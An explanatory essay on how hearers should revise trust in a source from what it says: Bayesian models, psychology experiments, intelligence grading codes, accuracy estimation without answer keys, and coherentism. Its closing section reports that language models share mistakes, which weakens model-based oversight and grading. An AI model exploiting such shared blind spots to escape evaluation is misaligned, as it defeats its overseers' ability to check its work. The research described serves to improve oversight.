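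Suppose the woman's trust in her colleague is 50%, and a guesser would say "yes" half the time. Out of 1,000 situations like hers, the firm moves in 100, and the colleague is a perfect source in 500 and a guesser in the other 500. The table counts the situations in which the colleague says "yes".

| | Perfect source | Guesser | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm will move | 50 | 25 | 75 |
| The firm will not move | 0 | 225 | 225 |
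| All "yes" reports | 50 | 250 | 300 |

The firm moves in 75 of these 300 situations, so her belief in the move should rise from 10% to 25%. The colleague is a perfect source in only 50 of them, so her trust in him should fall from 50% to 17%.

Let *h* be her belief in the claim before the report, *T* her trust before the report, and *a* the rate at which a guesser says "yes". Then

belief after a "yes" = *h*(*T* + *a*(1 − *T*)) / (*hT* + *a*(1 − *T*))

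trust after a "yes" = *hT* / (*hT* + *a*(1 − *T*)).

His "yes" should make her both believe the claim more and trust him less. It is evidence for the move because he is three times as likely to say "yes" if the firm is moving (75%) as if it isn't (25%). It is also evidence that he is guessing, because a guesser says "yes" half the time and a perfect source would say it only in the 10% of cases where the firm moves.

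If he had said "no", her trust would have risen to 64% and her belief in the move would have fallen to about 4%. She expects a "yes" 30% of the time and a "no" 70%, so her trust after he answers is still 50% on average. She therefore has no reason to lower her trust before he speaks.

Real colleagues don't answer by tossing coins, but Merdes and colleagues defend the guesser as a minimal picture of an unknown source, since a hearer seldom knows how a bad source arrives at its answers. The model can also represent partial reliability. To the hearer, a colleague who is 50% likely to be perfect, and otherwise guesses, has a 75% chance of being right.

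The model assumes that, before the report, the truth of the claim is independent of the reliability of the source. Whether the firm moves, for example, doesn't depend on whether this colleague is well informed. Merdes and colleagues mention an exception, the claim that people suffer from confirmation bias, because if it is true, the person making it is less likely to be reliable. The assumption is sensible in most cases, and it lets the hearer form the two estimates separately. Once the colleague says "yes", the estimates are linked, because if he is a perfect source, the firm is certain to move.

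### When an unlikely claim does no harm

In this model, trust falls when the claim is less likely to be true than a guesser is to say "yes", and rises when it is more likely. The woman thought the move only 10% likely, and a guesser would say "yes" 50% of the time, so her trust fell. If she had thought the move 60% likely, the same report would have raised her trust to 55%.

An unlikely claim therefore doesn't always count against its source. Suppose the colleague says that ticket 417 has won a lottery with 1,000 tickets. The chance of this was 0.1%, but a guesser picking a ticket at random would also name 417 only 0.1% of the time. So her trust in the colleague stays at 50%, and her belief that 417 won rises from 0.1% to about 50%.

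Now suppose he owns ticket 417 and, if he were not a perfect source, would claim half the time that it had won. Her trust in him should then fall from 50% to 0.2%, and her belief that the ticket won should rise only to 0.3%. Ticket 417 was equally unlikely to win in both cases, but a bad source is much more likely to name it when he owns it.

The figure of 17% therefore depends heavily on how often a guesser says "yes". Bovens and Hartmann use 50% as a default, but people may rarely invent stories about their firm moving. If a guesser would do so only 5% of the time, the colleague's report should *raise* the woman's trust in him to 67% and her belief in the move to 70%. This rate is an input to the model, so she has to estimate it from what she knows about office gossip.

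### Several sources agree

Three more colleagues now tell the woman, independently of each other and of the first, that the firm will move. She began with 50% trust in each, and a guesser again says "yes" half the time.

| Colleagues who have said "yes" | Belief that the firm will move | Trust in each of them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 50% |
| 1 | 25% | 17% |
| 2 | 50% | 33% |
| 3 | 75% | 50% |
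| 4 | 90% | 60% |

Each "yes" triples the odds of a move. As the move becomes more likely, the first colleague's report looks less like a guess, and her trust in him recovers even though he has said nothing more.

The earlier rule still applies if she compares a guesser's "yes" rate with how likely the *other* reports make the claim. When three colleagues agree, any two of their reports alone would make the move 50% likely, which equals the guesser's rate, so her trust in the third returns to its starting level. That trust can never rise above 67%, however many colleagues agree, because a guesser says "yes" to a true claim half the time.

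These figures also depend on her having an initial opinion about the move, though statisticians can estimate accuracy from agreement without one.

### Sources worse than guessing

The worst source in Bovens and Hartmann's model is a guesser, whose reports a hearer can ignore. Erik Olsson's 2011 model also allows for sources that are wrong more often than chance. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (2018), Collins, Hahn and colleagues call such sources anti-reliable and give the example of a used-car dealer whose praise for one car is a reason to prefer the other.

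Olsson's hearer does not sort sources into two kinds. She considers every possible reliability from 0% to 100% and gives each one a weight. If the average is *M*, her belief after a "yes" is

*Mh* / (*Mh* + (1 − *M*)(1 − *h*)).

She then multiplies the weight of each possible reliability *x* by *xh* + (1 − *x*)(1 − *h*), the probability that a source of that reliability would say "yes", and rescales the weights to add up to one. Her average estimate of the source's reliability therefore falls whenever she thought the claim less than 50% likely.

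| Average reliability before the report | Belief in the move before a "yes" | Belief after a "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 10% | 25% |
| 50% | 10% | 10% |
| 25% | 10% | 3.6% |

The first row matches Bovens and Hartmann's result. In the last row, the colleague's "yes" counts against the move. That makes sense for a known liar, but Merdes and colleagues worry that a hearer's starting assumptions can determine whether a report supports or undermines a claim. The worry is most serious with strangers, because the woman has little basis for choosing 75% rather than 25% for them.

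### How people revise their trust

Collins and colleagues tested whether people use the source to judge a claim and also use the claim to judge its source. Their participants read short texts. In one, a man called Michael recommended a remedy for a severe cough. Some participants read that he was a clinical nurse specialist, and others that he was a drug addict. He recommended either an expected remedy, plenty to drink, or an unexpected one, valium.

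In two experiments, participants rated how convincing the claim was before and after they learned who had made it. In two others, they rated the source before and after they read the claim. All ratings ran from 0 to 10.

| Experiment | Participants | What they rated | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 99, mostly recruited through Lund University | Claim, after learning of a reliable source | +1.84 |
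| | | Claim, after learning of an unreliable source | −0.72 |
| 2a | 79, recruited online | Claim, after learning of a reliable source | +2.23 |
| | | Claim, after learning of an unreliable source | −1.73 |
| 1b | 131, mostly recruited through Lund University | Source, after an expected claim | +0.45 |
| | | Source, after an unexpected claim | −1.12 |
| 2b | 79, recruited online | Source, after an expected claim | +0.51 |
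| | | Source, after an unexpected claim | −0.20 |

People did change their opinion of a source because of what it said, but the last result is unclear because its 95% range, −0.64 to +0.22, includes zero. This may be because the "unexpected" claims were less surprising to people recruited online. Before learning the source, participants in experiment 2a rated how convincing these claims were at an average of 4.31 out of 10, compared with 2.96 in experiment 1a. Both models predict only a small drop in trust when a claim is nearly as likely as not, although these ratings may not correspond to probabilities.

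Collins and colleagues think their results fit Olsson's model better than Bovens and Hartmann's, because unreliable sources made claims *less* convincing. But participants first read each claim without a source, and may have assumed that an ordinary, fairly sensible person had made it. When they learned that the speaker was a drug addict, they may have just dropped that assumption, without treating his word as evidence against the claim.

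Asking people twice about a source's reliability might also encourage them to change their answer. The third kind of experiment avoided this by never mentioning reliability. It divided 416 participants into three groups. Two of the groups imagined, for example, overhearing Michael make a claim and later hearing him say that a new medicine could prevent heart attacks and strokes. The first claim was expected for one group and unexpected for the other. The group that read the expected claim rated the second claim 0.64 points more convincing than the other group did. The third group read only the second claim, but comparisons with that group were inconclusive, so it isn't clear how much of the difference came from expected claims raising trust and how much from unexpected claims lowering it.

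In *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020) studied how trust recovers when sources agree. They ran two experiments with 100 people each. Participants read that the historical likelihood of the UK stock market crashing within six months was 5%, and that the likelihood of Norway's salmon population growing over five years was 85%. They considered whether each event would happen. Three economists then said in turn that they were completely certain of a crash, and three biologists said in turn that they were completely certain of the growth.

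In the first experiment, participants initially thought a crash 32% likely and rated economists 60% reliable. After the first economist predicted one, they believed more strongly in a crash but trusted him less. The data were about 11,000 times as likely if trust had changed as if it had not. When the other two economists agreed with him, trust in him recovered, and participants ended up rating all three about equally. Given the participants' average starting figures, and assuming that an unreliable economist guesses "yes" half the time, Bovens and Hartmann's model predicts that trust in the first economist should fall from 60% to 49%, then rise to 66% and 73% as the other two agree. Madsen and colleagues tested only whether trust moved in the predicted directions, so their results don't show that people follow these figures closely.

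The economists might have lost trust by sounding too certain about something hard to predict. But the biologists sounded equally certain, and trust in them hardly changed after the first report, as one would expect if the improbable content mattered. The comparison is imperfect because people may regard economists and biologists differently.

### Counting a report twice

A hearer gets the wrong answer if she lowers her trust in a source because of a report, then uses that lower trust to recalculate her belief in the same report. After her first colleague speaks, the woman lowers her trust in him to 17%. If she then recalculates her belief in the move using 17%, she gets 13%. The correct figure is 25%, because the formula for belief already allows for the possibility that he was guessing.

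She can make the opposite mistake with a claim she finds likely. Suppose she thought the move 60% likely. One "yes" should raise her belief to 82% and her trust to 55%. If she puts both new figures back into the formulas along with the same "yes", her belief rises to 94%, even though she has heard nothing new. She has used the claim to raise her trust in the man, then used that added trust to raise her belief in the claim, much as Roxanne used her fuel gauge's own readings as evidence that the gauge was reliable.

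A subtler mistake can arise when the same source reports more than once. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 5% chance that a pipeline is leaking, and a sensor of unknown quality reports a leak several times. For any given level of sensor reliability, errors are independent from one reading to the next. She uses Olsson's model and weights each possible reliability in proportion to its size, for an average of 67%, as Merdes and colleagues do in their simulations. The table compares three ways of calculating her probability that the pipeline is leaking.

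| Number of reports of a leak | Never revising trust | Revising trust and belief after each report | Weighing all the reports together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 2 | 17% | 10.4% | 14% |
| 3 | 30% | 8.1% | 17% |

Strangely, the middle method makes the engineer treat the sensor's third report of a leak as evidence *against* one, because the first two reports reduced her trust in the sensor to 43%.

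Her mistake is to keep only two figures after each report, one for the leak and one for the sensor, and to treat them as independent. They stop being independent after the first report, because the sensor is more likely to be good if there is a leak. She can avoid the mistake by keeping a figure for each combination of leak or no leak and good or bad sensor, as in the table of 300 "yes" reports, or by recalculating from her starting figures with all the reports so far whenever a new one arrives. Merdes and colleagues doubt that real people can do this, since they would have to remember every past report or anticipate every future one. People who revise step by step can also reach different conclusions when the same reports arrive in a different order.

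Merdes and colleagues also object that weighing everything together makes it pointless to revise trust, since the hearer can calculate her final belief directly from her starting figures. That is true for a single claim, but if the sensor later reports a fault in a different pipe, the engineer needs an up-to-date estimate of the sensor's quality.

Finally, a hearer may count one report several times because several people repeat it. If the woman's other three colleagues had only heard the rumour from the first, her belief in the move should stay at 25%, not rise to 90%. Madsen and colleagues tested a weaker kind of dependence. In their first experiment, participants learned that all three economists had attended the same school, which had either a good or a bad reputation. Trust in the economists and belief in a crash both fell, and fell further when the school had a bad reputation. The second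 experiment left out the school's reputation. The 51 participants who read that the experts had studied at the same school became less confident in both the claim and the experts, while the 49 who read that they had studied at different schools showed no clear change.

### How reasonable people can move apart

Differences in trust can also make people's beliefs diverge. Two readers think it 50% likely that a new tax has cost jobs. The first thinks the *Morning* newspaper has an 80% chance of being a perfect source and the *Evening* a 20% chance, and the second thinks the reverse. The *Morning* reports that the tax has cost jobs, and the *Evening* reports that it hasn't. If a newspaper that isn't perfect just guesses, saying "yes" half the time, the first reader should now be 86% confident that the tax has cost jobs, and the second only 14%.

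Each reader should also trust the other's newspaper less. The first reader's trust in the *Evening* drops from 20% to 5%, while her trust in the *Morning* falls only from 80% to 76%. The second reader's trust changes in the same way with the newspapers reversed.

Polarisation alone doesn't prove that people handled evidence in a biased way, though psychologists often attribute it to such bias. The two readers began with the same opinion about the tax and polarised while applying Bayes' theorem correctly. Their initial trust may still have been unreasonable, for example if they each chose a newspaper because it flattered them.

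In Bovens and Hartmann's model, a single "yes" report never lowers anyone's belief in the claim. In Olsson's it can, because people who consider a source anti-reliable become less confident of whatever it asserts. Collins and colleagues note that simulated groups using this kind of model typically polarise. They add that such distrust could spread easily, because people seldom catch a source in a proven falsehood but often hear claims that surprise them, and each surprise can lower their trust a little.

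### Does revising trust make beliefs more accurate?

Revising trust in a source because of what it claims may be consistent with Bayes' theorem but help little in practice. In *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018) simulated hearers who did not know how good their evidence was, and compared revising trust based on known outcomes with revising it based on expectations. The later work by Merdes and colleagues describes the simulations in detail and adds hearers who use a step-by-step version of Bovens and Hartmann's model.

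Each simulated hearer received ten reports about one claim from one source. Some used Olsson's model and others used Bovens and Hartmann's, starting with trust of about two-thirds. Another group kept the probability that a report was correct fixed at 66%. The simulations varied the source's reliability from 0% to 100% in steps of five percentage points and ran each combination of settings 1,000 times. The researchers then compared the hearers' final beliefs with the truth.

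When the hearers started with 50% belief in the claim, revising trust made little difference to their accuracy. None of them could handle a source that was consistently wrong. If a source says "yes" ten times to a false claim, a hearer who starts by trusting it becomes surer of both the claim and the source, because the ten reports agree with each other. Starting with no opinion of the source doesn't help, because in Olsson's model a hearer who puts its average reliability at 50% learns nothing from it.

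The researchers then told the hearers how often claims of this kind were true. This helped those using Olsson's model to recognise many bad sources. But when the source was very reliable and the claims were nearly always true or nearly always false, these hearers became less accurate than both hearers whose trust never changed and hearers using the same model without this information. They relied so heavily on their expectations that they almost ignored the reports. The pipeline example shows how this can happen, since the engineer starts to distrust the sensor just when it may be detecting something rare.

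Because the simulated hearers revised their beliefs step by step, they lost track of the link between the claim and the source. These results therefore don't count against Bayes' theorem, but they are a good reason for caution, because real people probably take the same shortcut. Someone who had checked the sensor against known leaks would not need to judge it by how surprising its reports were.

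### A code that requires two separate grades

Intelligence officers rate a report's source and its content separately, with a letter for the source and a number for the content. British naval intelligence developed this system during the Second World War, and people now call it the Admiralty code or the NATO system.

*Intelligence source and information reliability* explains that the letters run from A, for a source with a history of complete reliability, to E, for one with a history of invalid information. F means the source has too little history to judge. The numbers run from 1, for confirmed information, to 5, for improbable information, and 6 means the officer can't evaluate the information. A confirmed report from a moderately doubtful source gets C1, and an illogical story from a known liar gets E5.

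Under NATO's rules, officers must choose the letter and the number independently, because a single grade could be the same for a surprising report from an excellent source and a plausible one from a poor source. The first might justify an urgent search for confirmation, while the second might add almost nothing to what the agency already believed.

Officers don't seem to keep the grades as separate as the rules intend. Baker and colleagues found in 1968 that officers treated the two grades as strongly correlated, and Samet concluded in 1975 that they gave more weight to the number than to the letter. In 2019, Irwin and Mandel criticised the criteria, such as "usually reliable" for the letter B, as vague. They also suggested that B2 is a comfortable grade for an officer who may have to defend it later, because it presents the information as valuable without sounding overconfident.

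But a correlation between the grades doesn't prove that officers let one influence the other. Good sources produce more true reports than bad ones, and other sources can confirm true reports more often than false ones. Suppose officers graded 100 reports from excellent sources and 100 from poor ones, and later confirmed 80 of the first group and 30 of the second. The letters and numbers would be correlated even if the officers had assessed them independently. A better test would be to give officers the same report attributed to different sources and see whether the number changed.

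Even when an officer carefully keeps the two grades separate, a reader needs both to judge how accurate a report is. To study how readers combine them, Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) gave 74 intelligence analysts and 175 non-experts information with varying combinations of grades and asked them to rate its accuracy, informativeness, trustworthiness and usefulness.

### Whether the code and the model conflict

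The code and Bovens and Hartmann's model are compatible if the grades describe what an officer knew *before* the source made the report. The letter would then correspond to trust in the source, and the number to how likely the claim was given all the other evidence. In the woman's case these are 50% and 10%. The model requires exactly these two figures as separate inputs, which a reader then combines to get 25% for the claim.

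A reader may count the source twice if the number already takes it into account. Suppose an officer works out that the claim is now 25% likely and grades it accordingly. A reader sees that number beside a letter meaning 50% trust and adjusts the number for the letter. She multiplies the odds by three again and arrives at 50%, which would be correct if two independent sources had made the claim. Lowering the letter because the claim was surprising causes the opposite error. A reader who weighs the same report by the new trust of 17% will arrive at 13% instead of 25%.

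The independence requirement therefore helps prevent double counting. But the code doesn't make clear whether "confirmed" and "improbable" describe a claim before or after the officer considers who made it. "Confirmed" should at least mean confirmed by someone other than this source.

Reformers could keep the grades separate but define them better. An officer might give percentages for how often the source had been right on similar matters and how likely the claim was without this report. The officer should also note whether the source had any reason to make this particular claim, since the lottery example shows that the same improbable claim may or may not hurt a source's credibility. Percentages would make the vagueness of the current grades easier to see, but they could also make a guess look more precise than it is.

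Another proposal is a formal procedure that follows the officers' habit of giving the content more weight than the source. That may describe how officers think, but it is hard to justify as a general rule. How much a report should change a reader's mind depends on how likely the source was to make it if it was true, compared with if it was false, and those likelihoods depend mostly on the source.

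The model and the code still conflict over the source's *next* report. Under the model, a source that has just said something improbable may deserve less trust on another subject, even if nobody ever learns whether it was right. Under the code, the letter depends on the source's history of valid and invalid information, so an officer would have to wait until someone had checked the claim before changing it. The model uses evidence that the code leaves out. But an agency that downgrades every source that surprises it may stop listening to the one that has noticed something new, and the simulations suggest that this danger is greatest when the agency's expectations are strongest.

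## What agreement among sources shows when the truth is unknown

An intelligence agency might put the same questions to three informants long before anyone can check their answers. Under the Admiralty code, all three would get an F because they have too little history to judge. But the agency can see how often each pair of informants agrees and, under certain assumptions, use this to work out how accurate each one is. It doesn't need an opinion about which answers are true.

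### Three sources and no answer key

Suppose the questions have yes-or-no answers, half of which are "yes", and each source makes mistakes equally often in both directions. Suppose also that errors are independent given the truth, so one source's mistake on a question doesn't make another source more likely to get it wrong. Two sources with accuracies *p* and *q* then agree at a rate of *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), as a source and its checker do, but here the agency knows neither accuracy. An agreement rate of 74% fits two sources that are right 90% and 80% of the time, but it also fits 98% and 75%. Adding a third source solves this problem, because the agreement rates of the three pairs give three equations for the three unknown accuracies.

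The equations are easier to solve on a scale that starts at chance. For each source, let *a* = 2 × accuracy − 1, which is 0 for a guesser and 1 for a perfect source. For each pair, let *c* = 2 × agreement rate − 1. Multiplying out the formula shows that *c* for a pair is the product of the two *a* values:

*c*<sub>12</sub> = *a*<sub>1</sub>*a*<sub>2</sub>, *c*<sub>13</sub> = *a*<sub>1</sub>*a*<sub>3</sub>, *c*<sub>23</sub> = *a*<sub>2</sub>*a*<sub>3</sub>.

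Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third leaves only the first source:

*a*<sub>1</sub>² = *c*<sub>12</sub>*c*<sub>13</sub> / *c*<sub>23</sub>.

| Pair of informants | Agreement rate | *c* |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 74% | 0.48 |
| First and third | 66% | 0.32 |
| Second and third | 62% | 0.24 |

Here *a*<sub>1</sub>² is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24, or 0.64. So *a*<sub>1</sub> is 0.8, and the first informant is right 90% of the time. Dividing 0.48 and 0.32 by 0.8 gives 0.6 and 0.4 for the other two, who are right 80% and 70% of the time.

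Nobody has checked any of the answers, so this meets the definition of strong separation. It also differs from Roxanne's test of her fuel gauge because the informants could have done badly, since three guessers would have agreed only about half the time.

Real sources often make more mistakes in one direction than the other. Three forecasters who independently say "no" to 95% of questions, whatever the truth, will agree about 90% of the time. The formula rates each of them 95% accurate, though they are right only half the time. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) uses covariances instead of raw agreement. A covariance measures how much two sources' answers vary together beyond what their overall rates of "yes" would produce. For any two of the three forecasters, it is zero. If errors are independent, each pair's covariance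 is again the product of two numbers, one for each source.

### Liars and copies

Since *a*<sub>1</sub> squared is 0.64, *a*<sub>1</sub> could be 0.8 or −0.8. If it is −0.8, the three informants are right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, and they agree exactly as often as they would if they were right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. The agency therefore has to assume that its sources do better than chance. It only needs to know this about one of them, because the agreement rates then determine how reliable the other two are.

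Independence is a more troublesome assumption. Suppose A is right 90% of the time and works alone, while B and C are each right 80% of the time. The table gives the method's estimates when C copies every answer from B, and when B and C only share some mistakes and so agree 80% of the time instead of the 68% expected of independent sources.

| Source | True accuracy | Estimate if C copies B | Estimate if B and C share some mistakes |
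|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 74% | 81% |
| B | 80% | 100% | 89% |
| C | 80% | 100% | 89% |

In both cases the best source appears to be the worst. The last column requires the square root of 0.6, which is irrational, but accuracy on a finite set of questions is always a ratio of whole numbers. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) treats an irrational root as a sign that the independence assumption has failed. This sign is very sensitive, because even sources that work separately rarely have exactly uncorrelated errors on a particular set of questions.

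A fourth source allows a better test. If all four are independent, then *c*<sub>AB</sub>*c*<sub>CD</sub>, *c*<sub>AC</sub>*c*<sub>BD</sub> and *c*<sub>AD</sub>*c*<sub>BC</sub> must be equal, because each is the product of all four *a* values. Suppose C copies B, and D is independent and right 70% of the time. The first two products are then about 0.12 each and the third is 0.32, so the agency knows that not all four sources are independent. But it would see the same figures if B and C were always right and A and D, which were right 74% and 62% of the time, shared some mistakes.

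The agency has to find out which advisers have talked to each other to choose between these explanations. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013) suggests that errors may be nearly independent when advisers have not communicated, or when algorithms use different designs or sources of information. An investigator can look into these conditions without knowing any of the correct answers.

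The method also needs many questions. With 100 questions, an agreement rate of 62% could easily come out as 58%, and in the first example this would raise the estimate for the best informant from 90% to 99%.

### Dawid and Skene's algorithm

In 1979, the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a more general method, which works for any number of sources and possible answers. It estimates a table for each source, called a confusion matrix, of how often the source gives each answer when each answer is true. For yes-or-no questions, the table comes down to how often the source is right when the answer is "yes" and how often when it is "no". *DAiSEE* (2016), which used the algorithm to combine people's ratings of emotions in video clips, describes it in four steps:

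1. Choose a provisional answer to each question, for example by majority vote.
2. Score each source against the provisional answers to estimate its error rates.
3. Use those error rates to work out the most probable answer to each question, giving better sources more weight.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates settle.

In this example, each of the three informants errs equally often whether the true answer is yes or no. Out of 1,000 questions, they all agree on 510. The first disagrees with the other two on 110, the second on 150 and the third on 230.

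| Stage | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored against the majority | 89% | 85% | 77% |
| After one revision | 88% | 82% | 72% |
| Final estimate | 90% | 80% | 70% |

The majority vote overstates the accuracy of the weaker informants because each informant's own vote helps decide the majority. Later rounds correct this by giving the weaker informants' votes less weight. The result depends on the starting point, because the algorithm finds only the nearest peak of probability. If it began with the opposite of every majority answer, it would settle on estimates of 10%, 20% and 30%.

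Methods that estimate accuracy from agreement have done well in tests on real data, though researchers usually give them other information too. In *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017) estimated the accuracy of computer classifiers to within a few percent on four data sets. Their method used logical constraints as well as agreement. For example, if a classifier puts something in two mutually exclusive categories, at least one of its answers must be wrong.

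*BayesPath* (2026) applied a modified version of Dawid and Skene's algorithm to an AI system that identifies tissue in pathology slides. The algorithm identified the system's main mistakes, such as labelling heart as muscle, without labelled slides, but it started from an estimate for each slide. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used the algorithm to combine two language models' labels. With only two sources, agreement alone can't determine how accurate each one is, and the researchers started the algorithm from 400 human-labelled answers.

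### Paying sources to be sincere

None of this gives a source a reason to be honest. In *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005), Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed a way to reward honesty without knowing the truth. Their method, which they called peer prediction, pays each person according to how well her report predicts someone else's.

Suppose a website asks guests whether they enjoyed a hotel. Half of all hotels are good, and guests enjoy 80% of their stays at good hotels and 20% of their stays at bad ones. A guest who enjoyed her stay should think it 68% likely that another guest did too, and one who didn't should think it 32% likely. The website turns each guest's report into the matching prediction about a second guest's report. It then pays the first guest 1 − (1 − *q*)² dollars, where *q* is the probability that the prediction gave to the second guest's actual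 report. If the second guest is honest, the first can expect 78 cents for telling the truth and 65 cents for lying.

The scheme has an obvious weakness. If all the guests agree to say they enjoyed every hotel, each gets 90 cents. The website also has to know the probabilities in advance.

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, removes the second problem. Respondents answer a question and also predict how other people will answer it. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted:

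score = log(actual share / average predicted share).

One scoring method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. If 30% of respondents admit to having cheated in an exam, and the average prediction was that 20% would, "yes" scores 0.41 and "no" scores −0.13. A second score rewards accurate predictions. The method assumes that people treat their own experience as evidence about others. Someone who has cheated will then think cheating is more common than most people do, and so will expect more "yes" answers than the average prediction.

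In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, Weaver and Prelec (2013) tested the method mainly by asking people which items on a list they recognised. Some of the items did not exist, and people paid according to their truth-serum scores claimed to recognise fewer of these than control groups did.

Both schemes reward people for saying what they believe, so a false belief that everyone shares earns as much as a true one. A 2017 paper by Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy, listed on MIT's *Bayesian Truth Serum* page, uses people's predictions of others' answers to look for the truth. Suppose 60% of people answer "yes" when asked whether Sydney is the capital of Australia, but on average they predicted that 75% would. "No" is then more popular than expected, because people who know that the capital is Canberra also know that many others get it wrong. Their method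 would therefore choose "no", against the majority. The method depends on the people who are right knowing that others are mistaken.

### Whether a coherent story is probably true

Philosophers have asked whether agreement among witnesses can make a story believable when no single witness deserves belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, C. I. Lewis argued in 1946 that it can if each witness has some credibility. Laurence BonJour replied in 1985 that witnesses need no credibility of their own as long as they are independent.

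Michael Huemer proved in 1997 that Lewis was right if independence has its usual meaning, and Erik Olsson proved it more generally in 2002. Suppose a witness is equally likely to accuse John whether or not John is guilty. The accusation leaves the odds of John's guilt unchanged, and so does an equally useless accusation from a second, independent witness. The agency with three informants also relied on Lewis's condition, so its case does not support BonJour. It began with no record for any of them, but it had to assume that they did better than chance.

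*The Impossibility of Coherence* (Olsson, 2005) uses a model in which each witness is either completely reliable or names a suspect at random. In the table, the hearer gives each witness a 10% chance of being reliable, and all the suspects are equally likely to be guilty.

| Number of suspects | Probability of guilt after one witness names a suspect | After a second witness names the same suspect |
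|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 60% |
| 10 | 19% | 33% |
| 100 | 11% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 93% |

When two poor witnesses name the same person out of 1,000 suspects, that person's guilt can become nearly certain, because people naming suspects at random would hardly ever pick the same one. If the hearer gave the witnesses no chance of being reliable, their agreement would not change the probability of guilt.

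Olsson asked whether any measure of coherence (how well reports fit together) always rises with the probability that the reports are true. The table suggests why none does. One measure counts agreement as more coherent when there are more suspects, but the probability of guilt falls from 60% to 33% as the number of suspects rises from two to ten. A measure that ranked the cases the other way would fail between ten suspects and 1,000, where the probability rises again. Olsson proved that every measure that distinguishes such cases fails at some level of trust in the witnesses.

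Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, reached a similar conclusion by comparing two pairs of reports about different matters. A good source is a tenth as likely to make a report if it is false as if it is true. For a weak source, the ratio is one half.

| | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Both true, before any report | 20% | 10% |
| Exactly one true | 70% | 10% |
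| Neither true | 10% | 80% |
| Both true, after reports from good sources | 74% | 85% |
| Both true, after reports from weak sources | 35% | 29% |

Whichever pair someone calls more coherent, it is less likely to be true than the other at one of the two levels of reliability. Bovens and Hartmann found the same reversal with sets of three reports that were equally probable beforehand. So a hearer can't say how much coherence raises a story's probability until she has some idea of how reliable its sources are.

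Defenders of coherence dispute the assumptions. Huemer (2006), reviewing Olsson's *Against Coherence*, objects to measuring coherence only by the reports' content. He argues that an odd story becomes more coherent when three people tell it separately, but not when one man tells it three times. Duddy (2013), in *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism*, argues that the proofs about useless witnesses don't apply when testimonies agree on incidental details. Roche, in *Witness agreement and the truth-conduciveness of coherentist justification*, accepts that witnesses need some credibility, but denies that this rules out coherence as a guide to truth.

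Huemer later looked for a way around his own proof. In *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, he replaces independence with the weaker condition that, once one witness has accused John, the other is more likely to accuse him if he is guilty than if he is innocent. Suppose each accuses John half the time whether or not he is guilty, but they always give the same answer if he is guilty and answer independently if he isn't. They both accuse him in 50% of the guilty cases and 25% of the innocent ones, so two individually useless accusations double the odds of guilt. But they are both silent at the same rates, so their silence counts against him just as much.

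To avoid this, Huemer redefines a useless witness as one whose accusation doesn't change the probability that John is guilty if the other witness doesn't also accuse him. But under Huemer's conditions, the two witnesses accuse John together more often when he is guilty, while each accuses him alone equally often whether or not he is guilty. One witness's accusation is therefore evidence of guilt even before the other speaks, which gives each witness the slight credibility that Lewis asked for.

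Coherence among reports may be better evidence of whether the sources are reliable than of whether the reports are true. In *Reliability conducive measures of coherence* (2007), Olsson and Stefan Schubert found that in the simplest case, greater coherence on some measures makes it more probable that the sources are reliable. Schubert later proved that no measure has this property in general.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

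Developers now have language models grade one another, and some take a majority vote among several models in the hope that their mistakes will cancel out. Both work best if the models make different mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both models were wrong | Expected from random choice |
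|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company gave the same wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models from different companies. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed. Some of this overlap could come from errors in the answer key, where accurate models would agree on a right answer that was marked wrong. Tempting wrong options could also explain some of it, and in those cases anyone who relied on the models' agreement would be misled.

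Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that mistakes become more alike as models become more capable. They corrected for the fact that accurate models agree often simply because both are right. In its basic form, the correction is

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time should both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. If they do so on 91%, which is halfway from 82% to 100%, their similarity is 0.5. Goel and colleagues' full measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the models' confidence.

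*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If the models had been independent and each right only 75% of the time on yes-or-no questions, their majority vote would have been right about 98% of the time. For 98.4% of the legal questions, at least one model had the right answer, and the paper concludes that no way of combining answers can recover this knowledge without ground truth. The majority vote's failure doesn't quite prove that, because Dawid and Skene's algorithm would give the better models more weight, although shared mistakes can lead to errors there too.

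Shared mistakes also distort grading. Suppose a model that is right 80% of the time judges one that is right 60% of the time. If the weaker model repeats all of the judge's mistakes, it will score 80%. Kim and colleagues found this pattern when they used one model's answers to grade others. Weaker models got inflated scores, especially if they came from the same company as the judge, while stronger models lost marks wherever they were right and the judge was wrong.

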